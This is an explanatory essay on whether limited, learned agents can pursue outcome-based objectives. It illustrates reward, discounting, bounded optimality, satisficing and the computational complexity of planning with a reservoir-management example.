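# Can limited, learned agents pursue objectives defined by distant outcomes?

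## What is a consequentialist objective, and what limits does a learned agent have?

A consequentialist objective scores an agent only by the outcomes it brings about, however distant. A chess program that gains a point for a win and loses one for a defeat has such an objective. The usual alternative is an action-based objective, which scores the actions themselves, for instance by whether they follow a rule or match an expert's move in the same position. Some papers call these objectives deontological, after moral theories based on duties.

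A bounded agent has limited computation, memory, time and information. A learned agent gets its behaviour from training on data or reward rather than having it written by hand. Most of today's AI systems are both, and so are people, if "training" is understood loosely. It is far from obvious that such an agent can do well by a score that depends on what happens years after it acts.

### Outcomes, policies, environments and rewards

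For example, an agent might run a reservoir above a farming valley. Each day it releases or holds water, and its score depends on the valley's floods and harvests over many years. Holding water saves it for a dry summer but leaves less room for storm water.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe problems of this sort with very little machinery. There is a set of outcomes $\mathcal{O}$; for the reservoir, one outcome is one complete history of floods and harvests. There is a set of policies $\Pi$, where a policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the odds of each action, in every situation. "Release whenever the water stands above the red line" is a policy. The environment $\rho$ assigns to each policy a probability for every outcome, and the reward function $r$ attaches a number to each outcome. The best policy is the one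 with the highest expected reward. To get a policy's expected reward, multiply the reward of each outcome by its probability under that policy and add up the products:

$$\text{expected reward of } \pi = \sum_{o} r(o)\,\rho(o \mid \pi)$$

In a simplified example with made-up numbers, the history is a single season with three possible outcomes. A good harvest without a flood scores 1, a failed harvest 0 and a flood −1. Keeping the reservoir nearly full leads to these outcomes with probabilities 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, for an expected reward of 0.5. Keeping it half full changes the probabilities to 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, for an expected reward of 0.55. Half full is the better policy, though it produces fewer good harvests. The reward is consequentialist in the sense of Marklund and colleagues because the calculation doesn't include the days on which the agent opened the gates.

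An action-based score for the same job might give the agent a point for each day it did what a veteran operator did on a similar day. Someone can award that point the same evening by looking at one action. Choosing by outcomes requires knowing what the other policies would have earned, because 0.55 is neither good nor bad without that comparison. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) calls an evaluation local if it needs only the choice made, and global if it also needs the alternatives.

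*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) compared the two kinds of agent in a simulated rescue mission with hazardous areas. The utilitarian agent, which would cross a hazard to save an extra victim, broke the rule against entering hazards more often than any other design, while the agents with that rule built in never broke it. Less predictably, when crossing a hazard also slowed agents down, the rule-bound agent completed 81.3 percent of its assigned tasks, against 72.6 percent for an agent whose only objective was the assigned task. The task-only agent took shorter routes through the hazards and lost time there. This illustrates that an agent can aim only at a result and still achieve it less often than an agent that also follows a rule. It is weak evidence for rules in general, though, because it comes from one simulation whose designers added the time penalty.

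The contrast between outcomes and actions also depends on what the designer counts as part of an outcome. Philosophers now commonly take an act's outcome to include everything that would be the case if the agent performed it, including the act itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that, on this definition, one can restate a ban on lying as a ranking that puts every outcome containing the agent's lie below every outcome without it. Likewise, if the reservoir's history $o$ contains a log of the gates, $r$ can reward obedience to any rule about gates, and the contrast disappears. To preserve it, the designer has to limit the outcome to floods and harvests.

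The designer must also decide how many harvests one flood is worth, and any figure is partly a guess. Marklund and colleagues therefore separate the true reward $r^*$, which expresses what the designer wants, from the proxy reward $\hat{r}$ that the agent works with. A proxy objective is the one the designer hands over or trains on, and it only approximates the intended one. The paper's main theorems concern the damage a very capable agent can do by maximising a proxy.

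### Why designers score outcomes at all

Outcome scores arrive late and need comparisons, but they let a designer reward a result without knowing how to produce it. Marklund and colleagues give the example of curing cancer. Nobody can demonstrate the steps to an agent that learns by imitation, but a designer could still reward the cure.

The same idea appears as practical advice in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. Reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". For example, a chess agent should be rewarded only for winning, because if it is rewarded for capturing pieces, it may learn to capture them and lose the game.

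The freedom has a drawback, which the Gureckis Lab's teaching notes illustrate by comparing reward to a course grade. A student can tell from the grade how well the exam went, but gets no help with any particular question. Running the reservoir for thirty years involves about 11,000 daily choices, and a single score at the end does not show which of them produced it.

### Three meanings of "consequentialist"

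People use "consequentialist" to describe a moral theory, a kind of objective and a way of thinking, and they can easily switch between these meanings without noticing.

Consequentialism is oldest as a moral theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines it as the view that normative properties, such as the rightness of an act, depend only on consequences. This definition leaves open which consequences are good. Classic utilitarians counted pleasure and pain, but the entry notes that even an absurd theory, such as one that calls acts right if they increase the number of goats in Texas, would be consequentialist.

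A consequentialist objective involves no claim about right and wrong. For example, a rancher might reward an agent for the number of goats in Texas because he sells goats.

Many AI safety researchers use "consequentialist" to describe a way of thinking. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an essay on a reference site about AI alignment, divides it into the abilities to predict the outcomes of different actions, rank those outcomes, search for actions whose predicted outcomes rank high, and output those actions. A chess program that searches many moves ahead does all of this within the game. A person who goes to the airport to be in Oxford tomorrow also does all of this.

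An agent can have any one of these without the other two. A convinced utilitarian who keeps her promises out of habit holds the theory, but no outside score shaped her and she is not calculating anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most defenders of the theory never offered it as a method for making decisions. Theory and training can be separate in machines too. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a written constitution for a "consequentialist agent", which lets the agent use heuristics and even consider only nearby consequences. A designer could train a model to sound like that document without ever scoring the consequences of the model's actions.

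A system can be shaped by an objective without forecasting outcomes. Arbital gives the example of a program trained by reinforcement to win the video game Pong. The finished program need not contain any forecast of what happens if the paddle moves left; it may just repeat whatever won before. Natural selection is a larger example, because it does not represent the future at all but has produced organisms that are very good at reproducing. The essay calls such systems pseudoconsequentialist. The difference from real forecasting shows when the environment changes, as when human genes did not adjust at once to birth control.

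Something similar may hold for many deployed AI systems. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often train a model by reinforcement learning, stop early, and deploy it with its parameters frozen. The frozen model is not explicitly optimising anything. They say further research is needed on whether it behaves as if it were.

In the remaining case, a system plans without an outcome objective or a moral theory. A model trained purely to imitate a person who plans has an action-based score, which measures how closely its actions match the person's. Arbital argues that a system which imitates a planner must represent the planning internally. That is a bit strong, since a large enough table of memorised responses would work in familiar situations. In unfamiliar ones, it is hard to see how the imitation could stay accurate without representing the planning.

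The three are separable but related. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced humans, who plan. Arbital cites this as a reason to suspect that strong enough selection for almost any result will tend to produce planners.

### Reinforcement learning in plain words

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly receives the current state, a description of its situation, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a numerical reward and a new state. A good state contains everything about the past that still affects the future, so for the reservoir it would include the water level, the season and the snow in the mountains. The agent's goal is to maximize the return, which is the total reward over time.

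Not every reward signal is a consequentialist objective. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot arm that earns +1 for each object it puts in place and a small penalty at each step for jerky movement. The +1 rewards a result, but the penalty depends on how the arm moves, so the objective is only partly consequentialist.

How far ahead should the total run? The number of steps over which outcomes count is the horizon. A chess game sets its own horizon by ending. The reservoir has no last day, and an endless sum of rewards can grow without limit, so practitioners usually multiply each reward by a weight that shrinks with delay:

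$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls discounting the mathematically simplest way to handle interactions of unbounded length. When $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward matters, and he warns that an agent that takes it may lose access to larger rewards later. Values close to 1 are common in practice, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026).

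Small changes in $\gamma$ near 1 greatly affect how much distant rewards count. With daily steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, a harvest one year away has about 2.6 percent of the weight of a harvest today. With $\gamma = 0.999$, that rises to 69 percent, but a harvest ten years away has only 2.6 percent. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) shows that for any small tolerance there is a step after which all later rewards together change the suitably scaled return by no more than that tolerance. For $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1, and a tolerance of one percent, this is step 459. A designer who cares about decades of harvests but trains with $\gamma = 0.99$ has therefore given the agent a proxy objective that places almost no weight on harvests more than about fifteen months away.

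A value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward from a given situation. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) use a task in which each step gives a reward of −0.04 and the large rewards, +1 and −1, come only at the end. A position one step short of the +1 gives almost no reward itself, but its value is high because it leads to the +1. Similarly, a full reservoir in May is valuable because of the harvest it can support months later.

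An agent uses a world model to predict what will follow from an action. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) makes the standard distinction between model-based methods, which use or learn a world model in order to plan, and model-free methods, which do not use one. A Pong player that repeats the moves that won before is model-free.

### Computation, data and predictability

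In the standard discounted problem, at least one deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, a textbook result given in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Finding such a policy is the difficulty. Marklund and colleagues represent a very capable agent as an idealised one that knows the environment and picks the best of all policies, but a learned agent does neither.

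First, the agent lacks the computation to examine everything it could do, even if it knows the rules. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of Rubik's cube, which a person can understand completely and still be unable to solve. If the reservoir agent chooses between two actions each day, it has $2^{30}$, or 1,073,741,824, possible plans for the next 30 days. A computer that tested a million plans a second would need about 18 minutes to test them all. For 60 days, it would need about 36,500 years. These plans fix every action in advance. If the agent instead searches over policies that consider only which of ten levels the water is at, it has just $2^{10}$, or 1,024, to test, so the computation needed depends heavily on what the agent searches over. A literature review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), lists consequentialist designs as both efficient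 to implement and computationally complex. Both can be true, because a score can be short to write down and take a lot of computation to maximise.

Limited data also constrains the agent. It does not start out knowing $\rho$ and has to learn it from records or experience, which may not include the events that matter most. If a ruinous flood has a one percent chance of occurring in any given year, ten years of records will contain no such flood about 90 percent of the time. A faster computer would not make up for the missing data.

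Limited predictability would remain even without the other two limits. The idealised agent, which knows $\rho$ exactly, still knows only how likely each outcome is under each policy. Today's water levels and weather maps may not determine whether a storm will arrive next spring, and longer records would improve the agent's estimate of the odds without removing the uncertainty. Even if the reservoir agent knew the exact odds and chose the better policy, the half-full one, there would still be a flood in one season in twenty.

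## What would count as success for an agent that cannot compute the best action?

The agent at the half-full reservoir picked the better policy, so a flood there does not show that it chose badly. An agent that never found out which policy was better is harder to judge, especially if it didn't have enough time to find out. Nearly every bounded agent falls short of the best of all policies, so that standard alone can't separate a good agent from a hopeless one.

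### A criterion is not a method

A criterion is the standard for judging a choice, while a decision procedure is the method an agent uses to make it. Bales (1971) argued in *Act-utilitarianism* that people confuse the two when they make a common objection to utilitarianism, that nobody can add up all the consequences of an act before acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of investing, where the criterion is total return but the best decision procedure may be to buy an index fund.

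In *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, a Polish version of the argument, Bales (1973) details the complaints. One is that someone who sits beside a drowning man weighing whether to rescue him has in effect decided against it. Another is that calculation leads to a regress. An agent choosing between A and B could spend time calculating, but calculating is itself an act, C, so a consistent calculator must compare A, B and C. That comparison is a further act, D, and so on. Utilitarians usually answer with rules of thumb such as "help people in trouble", but critics respond that the agent must still decide in each case whether to follow the rule.

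Bales thinks all of this counts only against choosing acts by estimating and comparing their consequences. The right acts may still be the ones with the best consequences, even if calculation is a hopeless way to find them.

Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality* (1984) describes a "sophisticated consequentialist", who is committed to the life with the best outcomes but not to any particular way of making decisions. She avoids a regress of deliberating about how long to deliberate by forming standing habits. She gives more time to important choices and less to trivial ones, without first working out how much. In emergencies she acts at once, which sometimes leads her to do something that a minute's thought would have ruled out. Railton accepts that the act is then wrong, even though it came from the best habit she could have had. A designer likewise needs to judge a trained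 policy separately from its individual actions, because the best obtainable policy can still make mistakes.

The obvious objection is that a standard nobody can apply guides no one. Bales imagines a man who learns that he should do whatever maximises utility and replies that he wanted to know which act that was. Bales says that, strictly, the man has his answer, which is to do the act that maximises utility. That is true, but it does little to help him identify the act. The critics were responding to a position people did hold, since Bales quotes the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart presenting the theory as a method for deciding what to do.

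A better reply is that people can use the criterion to choose among decision procedures instead of individual actions. Railton says that which ways of deciding work best, and when, is a difficult empirical question. In chess, for example, checkmate is a clear objective, but Agrawal and Danks point out in *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents* that players can almost never pursue it by exhaustive calculation. They rely on principles such as "control the center", which are justified by helping to win games. A player who sees a forced checkmate in three moves will give up the center to get it.

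This reply works only if someone can find out what outcomes the procedures lead to. The reservoir's designer could run two policies through a thousand simulated decades and keep the better one. If nobody can simulate the outcome or wait for it, the criterion is still definite, but it is as hard to apply to procedures as it was to acts.

### Stopping at good enough

The economist Herbert Simon started from the fact that real decision-makers have limited time and ability to deliberate, and he studied what he called satisficing. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes a satisficing agent as one that deliberates until it finds a solution that meets a preset "aspiration level", and then stops.

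Suppose the reservoir agent has an aspiration level of 0.5 and evaluates the nearly full policy first. That policy has an expected reward of 0.5, so the agent stops and never discovers that the half-full policy has an expected reward of 0.55. With an aspiration level of 0.9, the agent might search forever.

In simple cases, one can calculate how good a policy must be for the agent to stop searching. Suppose the scores of possible policies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each evaluation subtracts 0.02 from the agent's final score. If the agent already has a policy that scores 0.8, another evaluation has a 20 percent chance of finding a better one, and the average improvement would then be 0.1. The expected gain is 0.02, which equals the deduction, so the agent should search until it finds a policy that scores at least 0.8. This calculation requires knowing how the scores are spread,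 which a real agent may not know.

Russell and Subramanian say that Simon's work describes real decision-makers but gives no general account of how a limited agent should be built. Choosing even the best aspiration level improves only one setting and leaves the rest of the agent's design unchanged.

### From the best action to the best program

Their 1995 paper compares four standards of rationality. A perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility at every instant, given the information it has. It does not have to know the future, but it must choose without taking any time to think. No real agent can do this outside trivial environments.

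A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that would have been right when it started thinking. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game meets this standard, but it may take $10^{50}$ times too long, so it loses when its clock runs out.

An agent could choose its computations as carefully as its moves, through metareasoning, which is reasoning about what to think about and for how long. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after allowing for the time and effort that deliberation takes. In chess, this would mean examining whichever positions lead to the best move before time is up. Selecting those positions also takes computation, often more than the original problem, so the regress that Bales described returns. Simple limits on search depth work well in practice, though nothing shows that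 they are the best limits. More recently, *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) builds memory limits into the decision problem itself, partly to model resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of scarce mental resources.

Russell and Subramanian's own proposal is bounded optimality. It asks which program the designer should install, and leaves open which action or which line of thought would have been ideal on a particular occasion. The best program is

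$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $M$ is the machine, with its particular speed and memory, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs that can run on it, and $l$ is one of those programs. $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of environments the agent might face, each with a probability. The value $V$ is the utility of the history that results when $l$ runs on $M$, averaged over those environments and weighted by probability.

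"Argmax" means the choice of $l$ that makes $V$ largest. Because $M$ appears in the formula, computing too slowly can lower a program's score. If the reservoir program is still computing when the storm arrives, the gates stay where they were and the flood lowers the score. The definition doesn't require the program to predict outcomes or even to contain the utility function, so a table of habits could score highest.

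A finite machine always has at least one best program, because it can hold only finitely many programs. The paper's example is chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, or $2^{26}$ bits. This computer can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected results under tournament rules, though nobody knows which.

Choosing programs instead of actions can change what rational agents do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If unlimited players repeat the game a known number of times, constant betrayal is the only equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that largely cooperative play can also be an equilibrium when each player is a program with sufficiently limited memory.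 The best program for a limited machine may therefore use a different strategy from the unlimited agent's instead of approximating it.

### Choosing a program under a deadline

To show that someone can actually build a bounded-optimal agent, Russell and Subramanian treat decision procedures as sealed boxes. Each has a runtime and a quality, which is the expected reward of following its advice. The program runs its procedures in a fixed order. When the deadline arrives, or the list ends, the agent acts on the best advice it has so far. Their example has three procedures:

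| Procedure | Runtime | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

If the agent knows the deadline, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that will finish in time. With a six-second deadline, that is the medium procedure.

Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the first ten seconds, and a signal announces it. The slow procedure finishes before the deadline 30 percent of the time, so running it alone earns 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The medium procedure finishes half the time and earns 0.25. Running the quick procedure and then the medium one also earns 0.25, because the agent has only the quick advice if the deadline falls between seconds 2 and 7, and the medium advice after that. No program built from these procedures earns more than 0.25, so an agent that always runs the slow procedure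 to get the best advice earns less than it could.

The paper's larger example is a simulated mail sorter that must read each handwritten zip code before the next letter arrives. The designer can choose from 40 neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. The best sequence of networks scored about 7 percent higher than the best single network on the same hardware, when each ran at its best arrival rate of about six letters a minute. The sequence was also more robust to irregular arrivals. The accuracy curve was assumed, so the 7 percent is an illustration, not a measurement of a real sorter.

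### A program for an unknown deadline

Finding the exact best program is realistic only in small problems like these. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if giving its machine a fixed speed-up, or a fixed multiple of memory, is enough to make it match every other program on the original machine. In the worst-case version there must be constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every complexity $n > n_0$,

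$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $kM$ is the same machine made $k$ times faster, or given $k$ times the memory, and $V^*$ is the program's lowest value in any environment of complexity $n$. The same $k$ must work for environments of any complexity. Computer scientists make a similar allowance when they call two sorting methods equally good even though one takes twice as long.

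A designer can build a program of this kind without knowing the deadline by running, one after another, the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on. Of the three procedures above, none finishes within one second, the quick one is best for two and four seconds, and the slow one is best for eight. The combined program therefore runs the quick procedure twice and then the slow one.

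On the original machine this wastes time because the slow procedure would not finish until second 11, and the program earns only 0.16 under the ten-second uncertainty. On a machine four times faster, the program has the quick advice after half a second and the slow advice after 2.75 seconds. At every moment its advice is at least as good as that of quick-then-medium on the original machine, and its expected reward is about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for quick-then-medium.

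A fourfold speed-up is enough because the deadlines on the designer's list double. For any deadline $t$, the next deadline on the list is less than $2t$. The programs for deadlines up to and including that one take less than $4t$ in total, so a machine four times faster finishes them all before $t$. If the component programs themselves need faster machines to compete, the total speed-up needed is four times theirs.

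The program still needs a rule for when to stop. If there is a deadline, a signal can stop it then. If there is no deadline but the value of the result falls steadily as the program thinks, the designer can set a score at which it stops. This score is Simon's aspiration level, now set by calculation.

### Can anyone find the best program?

The objection that an agent cannot compute the best action also applies to bounded optimality one level up, because the designer cannot find the best program by testing all $2^{2^{26}}$ candidates. Part of the reply is that the designer searches once, beforehand, perhaps on a much larger machine, so the computation is spread over all the agent's later decisions. The search can also require little computation when the problem has enough structure. Forty mail-sorting networks allow about a trillion candidate sequences even after those in a pointless order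 are discarded, but with runtimes of 1 to 40 seconds, the paper's algorithm needs on the order of a million steps.

That saving depends on having a short list of sealed procedures with known runtimes. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to reach among programs in general. Their looser standard helps, but it can be too generous. A program can meet it while needing a machine a million times faster, which doesn't help anyone who has to act today. The quick-quick-slow program needed a machine only four times faster, and it still performed considerably worse on the original one.

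The answer also depends on the probabilities the designer assigns to environments. Medium alone and quick-then-medium tied when deadlines fell anywhere in the first ten seconds, so a designer who assumed that range had no reason to prefer either program. But if deadlines actually fall within the first five seconds, medium alone never finishes and earns nothing, while quick-then-medium earns 0.12.

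The doubling construction works for any distribution of announced deadlines, so it protects against mistakes about timing, but not against mistakes about which actions are good. If ten years of river records contain no ruinous flood and the designer assumes they are representative, the best program for $\mathbf{E}$ is the best program for a river that never has one. Judging programs by their worst case removes the need for probabilities, but a very unlikely environment may then determine the ranking.

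Training is a search over programs, and it usually stops short of the best one. Russell and Subramanian bound the shortfall for a learner that acquires procedures from experience and then arranges them in a sequence. They prove that, with high probability, the program it builds earns at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$ less than the best one. Here $\epsilon$ is the most by which a learned procedure falls short of the best one with the same runtime, and $\epsilon_q$ is the largest error in estimating a procedure's quality. The estimation error counts twice because the learner may overrate the sequence it picks and underrate a better one. If $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and $\epsilon_q$ is 0.01, the bound is 0.04.

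The theorem assumes a learning method that reliably comes close to the best available procedure. Ordinary training of a large neural network, which adjusts one program in many small steps, has no such guarantee. The theorem also assumes that every training episode comes from a fixed distribution, which may not hold once an agent's learning changes the situations it meets. Each episode also ends with a single action whose reward depends only on that episode. Russell and Subramanian leave delayed rewards to later work, so their theorems do not cover thirty years of reservoir management, although their definition does.

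Even without a guarantee, the definition distinguishes two kinds of failure that are hard to tell apart from an agent's behavior. A trained agent may do badly because training missed a better program that the machine could have run, or because the machine cannot run a better one. More training might fix the first problem but not the second.

### A scale of success

Four standards are useful for judging a bounded agent. The thresholds below come from the three procedures, with the deadline at any point in the first ten seconds.

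| Standard | Expected reward the agent must reach | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | The most any policy could earn if thinking took no time | 0.70 |
| Near-optimum | Within a stated margin of the exact optimum, here 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Best for the machine | The most any program can earn on this machine | 0.25 |
| Better than a stated baseline | More than a named alternative, here the quick procedure alone | above 0.16 |

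The gap between 0.70 and 0.25 is due entirely to thinking time. It shrinks on a machine four times faster, where the best program earns about 0.58. But the best program for a machine can still do badly. If every deadline fell within the first two seconds, the best program on the original machine would earn nothing.

The standards also differ in how hard it is to show that an agent meets them. Showing that a program is the best for its machine requires showing that no other program the machine could run would do better, and nobody can do that for a large neural network. Near-optimality can be easier to show, because an upper limit on what any policy can earn is enough. If someone proves that no reservoir policy can earn more than 0.6, then an agent that earns 0.55 is within 0.05 of the optimum, and nobody has to check the other programs its machine could run.

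Experiments most often measure success against a baseline, because this requires only a comparison. An aspiration level can serve as a baseline expressed as a number. How much it means to beat a baseline depends on which one is chosen. For the reservoir, beating the veteran operator over thirty years would be a real achievement, unlike beating a gate that opens at random, but confirming it would require waiting thirty years or trusting a simulator.

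## How much computation does choosing by consequences take?

Suppose the reservoir's designer has a perfect simulator that instantly returns the outcome of any plan. She no longer has to wait thirty years for results, but she still has to decide which plans to try, and there may be far too many to try them all. Computational complexity theory studies how quickly the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) applies this theory to moral choices and introduces it with the example of a salad bar.

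### Four degrees of difficulty

Suppose a diner knows how good each ingredient tastes and wants to make the best salad. One method is to include every ingredient that tastes good by itself. With $n$ ingredients this takes $n$ checks, so doubling the ingredients doubles the work. Theorists usually call a problem tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, which means some method always solves it within a fixed power of the problem's size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ steps.

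The method fails if the diner likes sun-dried tomatoes and likes pineapple but finds them disgusting together. If any combination can taste better or worse than she would expect from its ingredients, she has to consider all $2^n - 1$ salads. With 30 ingredients and one salad a second, that takes about 34 years. Each new ingredient doubles the work, as each extra day did for the reservoir's fixed plans. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore handle only about ten more ingredients in the same time.

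Some problems seem to need this kind of search even though a correct answer is easy to check. A donor with \$101,000 has applications for \$14,000, \$23,000, \$31,000, \$47,000 and \$58,000, and wants to know whether any of them add up to exactly her budget. If someone suggests the second, third and fourth, she can confirm the answer by adding them. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The donor's problem is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method, but nobody has proved it.

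PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, a hiker might ask whether she can be home on day 30 whatever the weather does, if she chooses each move after seeing the weather so far. She can check one sequence of moves and weather at a time, reusing the same page of notes, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of days. A complete plan is also hard to check, because it must include a response to every possible sequence of weather. The hardest problems in PSPACE are called PSPACE-complete, and they are at least as hard as anything in NP.

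A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time and memory. One example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. Running the program answers the question if it stops, but a program that is still running after a year might stop later. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem for all programs. If one could, a programmer could write a program that uses the algorithm to predict whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

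### Combinations of actions

Stenseke first gives the consequentialist agent an oracle that reports the value of any action's outcome in one step. Choosing the best of $n$ single actions then takes about $n$ steps. If each outcome has several values to add up, such as pleasure and fairness, the number of steps is multiplied by the number of values. Plans of at most two actions are still manageable, because ten actions allow 55 such plans, or 100 if the order matters.

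Choosing becomes difficult when a plan may contain any number of the available actions. Four actions allow 15 plans if order is irrelevant and 64 if it matters. Ten actions allow 1,023 plans if order is irrelevant and 9,864,100 if it matters. Order matters for a reservoir, because releasing water before a storm has a different result from releasing it afterward. At one plan a second, an agent with ten actions would need 114 days to check every ordered plan with its oracle.

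This result does not depend on any unproved conjecture. If the agent can learn nothing about one plan's value from the values of the others, any plan it skips might be the best. That assumption is extreme, because the effects of real actions usually follow some pattern. If the effects simply added up, the agent could take every beneficial action and leave the rest, as in the diner's first method. Many planning problems that describe actions compactly, by what each requires and changes, do follow a pattern, but Stenseke notes that they are still PSPACE-complete.

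### Working out what causes what

A real agent has no oracle, so it has to calculate how likely each outcome is. Stenseke considers agents that do this with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. His example has eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is raining, whether the railway staff are stressed, whether a trolley runs away and whether someone pulls a lever. Eight yes-or-no variables have 256 possible combinations of values, and thirty have over a billion.

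Sometimes the agent can avoid listing the combinations. Suppose heavy snow makes a fast melt more likely, and a fast melt makes a flood more likely. Heavy snow has a probability of 0.3, and the melt is fast with probability 0.6 after heavy snow and 0.1 otherwise. The overall probability of a fast melt is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25. The agent no longer needs to consider the snow. If a flood has probability 0.4 after a fast melt and 0.02 after a slow one, the overall probability of a flood is 0.115. In a chain like this, each extra variable adds only a few multiplications.

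In a tangled network the agent can't forget earlier variables so easily, because several later ones still depend on them. Stenseke reports that exact calculation is NP-hard for networks in general. The difficulty shows up in a network of thirty independent coin tosses and a final variable that is true only if the tosses satisfy a long list of logical conditions. The final variable has a probability above zero exactly when some combination of results meets all the conditions, and finding out whether one exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

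The same construction shows where approximation helps. If the probability is 0.3, the agent can estimate it well by simulating the tosses a few thousand times and counting how often the final variable is true. But if only one of the $2^{30}$ combinations makes the variable true, the simulations will almost certainly miss it, and the agent will estimate the probability as zero. That error of about one in a billion rarely matters, unless the outcome is a catastrophe. Observations also make sampling harder, because the agent has to discard simulated histories that don't match what it has seen. According to Stenseke, even approximating these probabilities is NP-hard in general.

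There are exceptions. One algorithm Stenseke cites gives good approximations in polynomial time if the network contains no conditional probabilities very close to zero. Other methods work when the network is close to a simple branching tree. But Stenseke warns that a network simplified to meet such conditions may no longer describe the real causes. For example, an agent could speed up its calculations by leaving out a rare dam failure, which is one of the outcomes its designer cares about most.

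### Planning when the agent sees everything

A Markov decision process is a planning problem in which the odds of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. In the fully observed version, the agent always knows the state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) report in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that polynomial-time methods already existed for finding the best policy over a finite horizon, and over an infinite horizon with discounted rewards or average costs.

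Dynamic programming, the usual method for finite horizons, works backwards from the last day. Suppose the reservoir has ten water levels, the agent has two actions and the horizon is 30 days. For the last day, the agent finds the better action at each level and records that action's expected reward. For the day before, it adds each action's immediate reward to the recorded values of the levels that might follow, weighted by their probabilities, and records the better total. It repeats this step for each earlier day. There are $2^{300}$ possible policies, a number with 91 digits, but the method finds the best one with about 6,000 multiplications.

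Planning thirty years of daily decisions would take only about 2.2 million multiplications, because the agent can treat alike all histories that lead to the same water level. A distant horizon alone therefore does not make planning intractable.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that these problems are P-complete, meaning that they are among the hardest that computers can solve in polynomial time. Dividing the work among a huge number of processors is therefore unlikely to speed it up dramatically, although it does so for deterministic problems, where each action has only one possible result.

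"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states, which can be enormous. Ten reservoirs with ten levels each have ten billion joint states, though a designer could describe the system on one page. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* separates problems that list every state from those that describe states through variables, such as the level of each reservoir. For very compact descriptions, *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* proves, without assuming anything about NP, that no method can compute the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description.

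### Planning when part of the state is hidden

Now suppose the agent cannot see how much snow is in the mountains and has only a river gauge, which makes the problem partially observed. If heavy and light snow are equally likely, and the gauge reads high 80 percent of the time after heavy snow and 30 percent of the time after light snow, one high reading raises the probability of heavy snow to 73 percent. A second independent one raises it to 88 percent. The best action depends on these probabilities, which depend on the whole sequence of readings. With one reading a day, either high or low, a complete 30-day plan has to cover $2^{30} - 1$ situations, or about a billion.

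Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the finite-horizon version is PSPACE-complete. They also showed that an agent with polynomial time and memory for its decisions probably can't carry out an optimal policy in general, even after unlimited computation beforehand. For a learned agent, training is that earlier computation. Training can greatly reduce the time the agent needs to make good decisions, but no amount of it is likely to produce a fast program that chooses optimally in the hardest problems of this type.

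The problem becomes undecidable over an infinite horizon. *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* explains that the problem is posed this way because planners usually don't know in advance how many steps a goal will take. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that no algorithm can always determine whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that this result holds even if the agent observes nothing, so allowing observations cannot make the general problem decidable.

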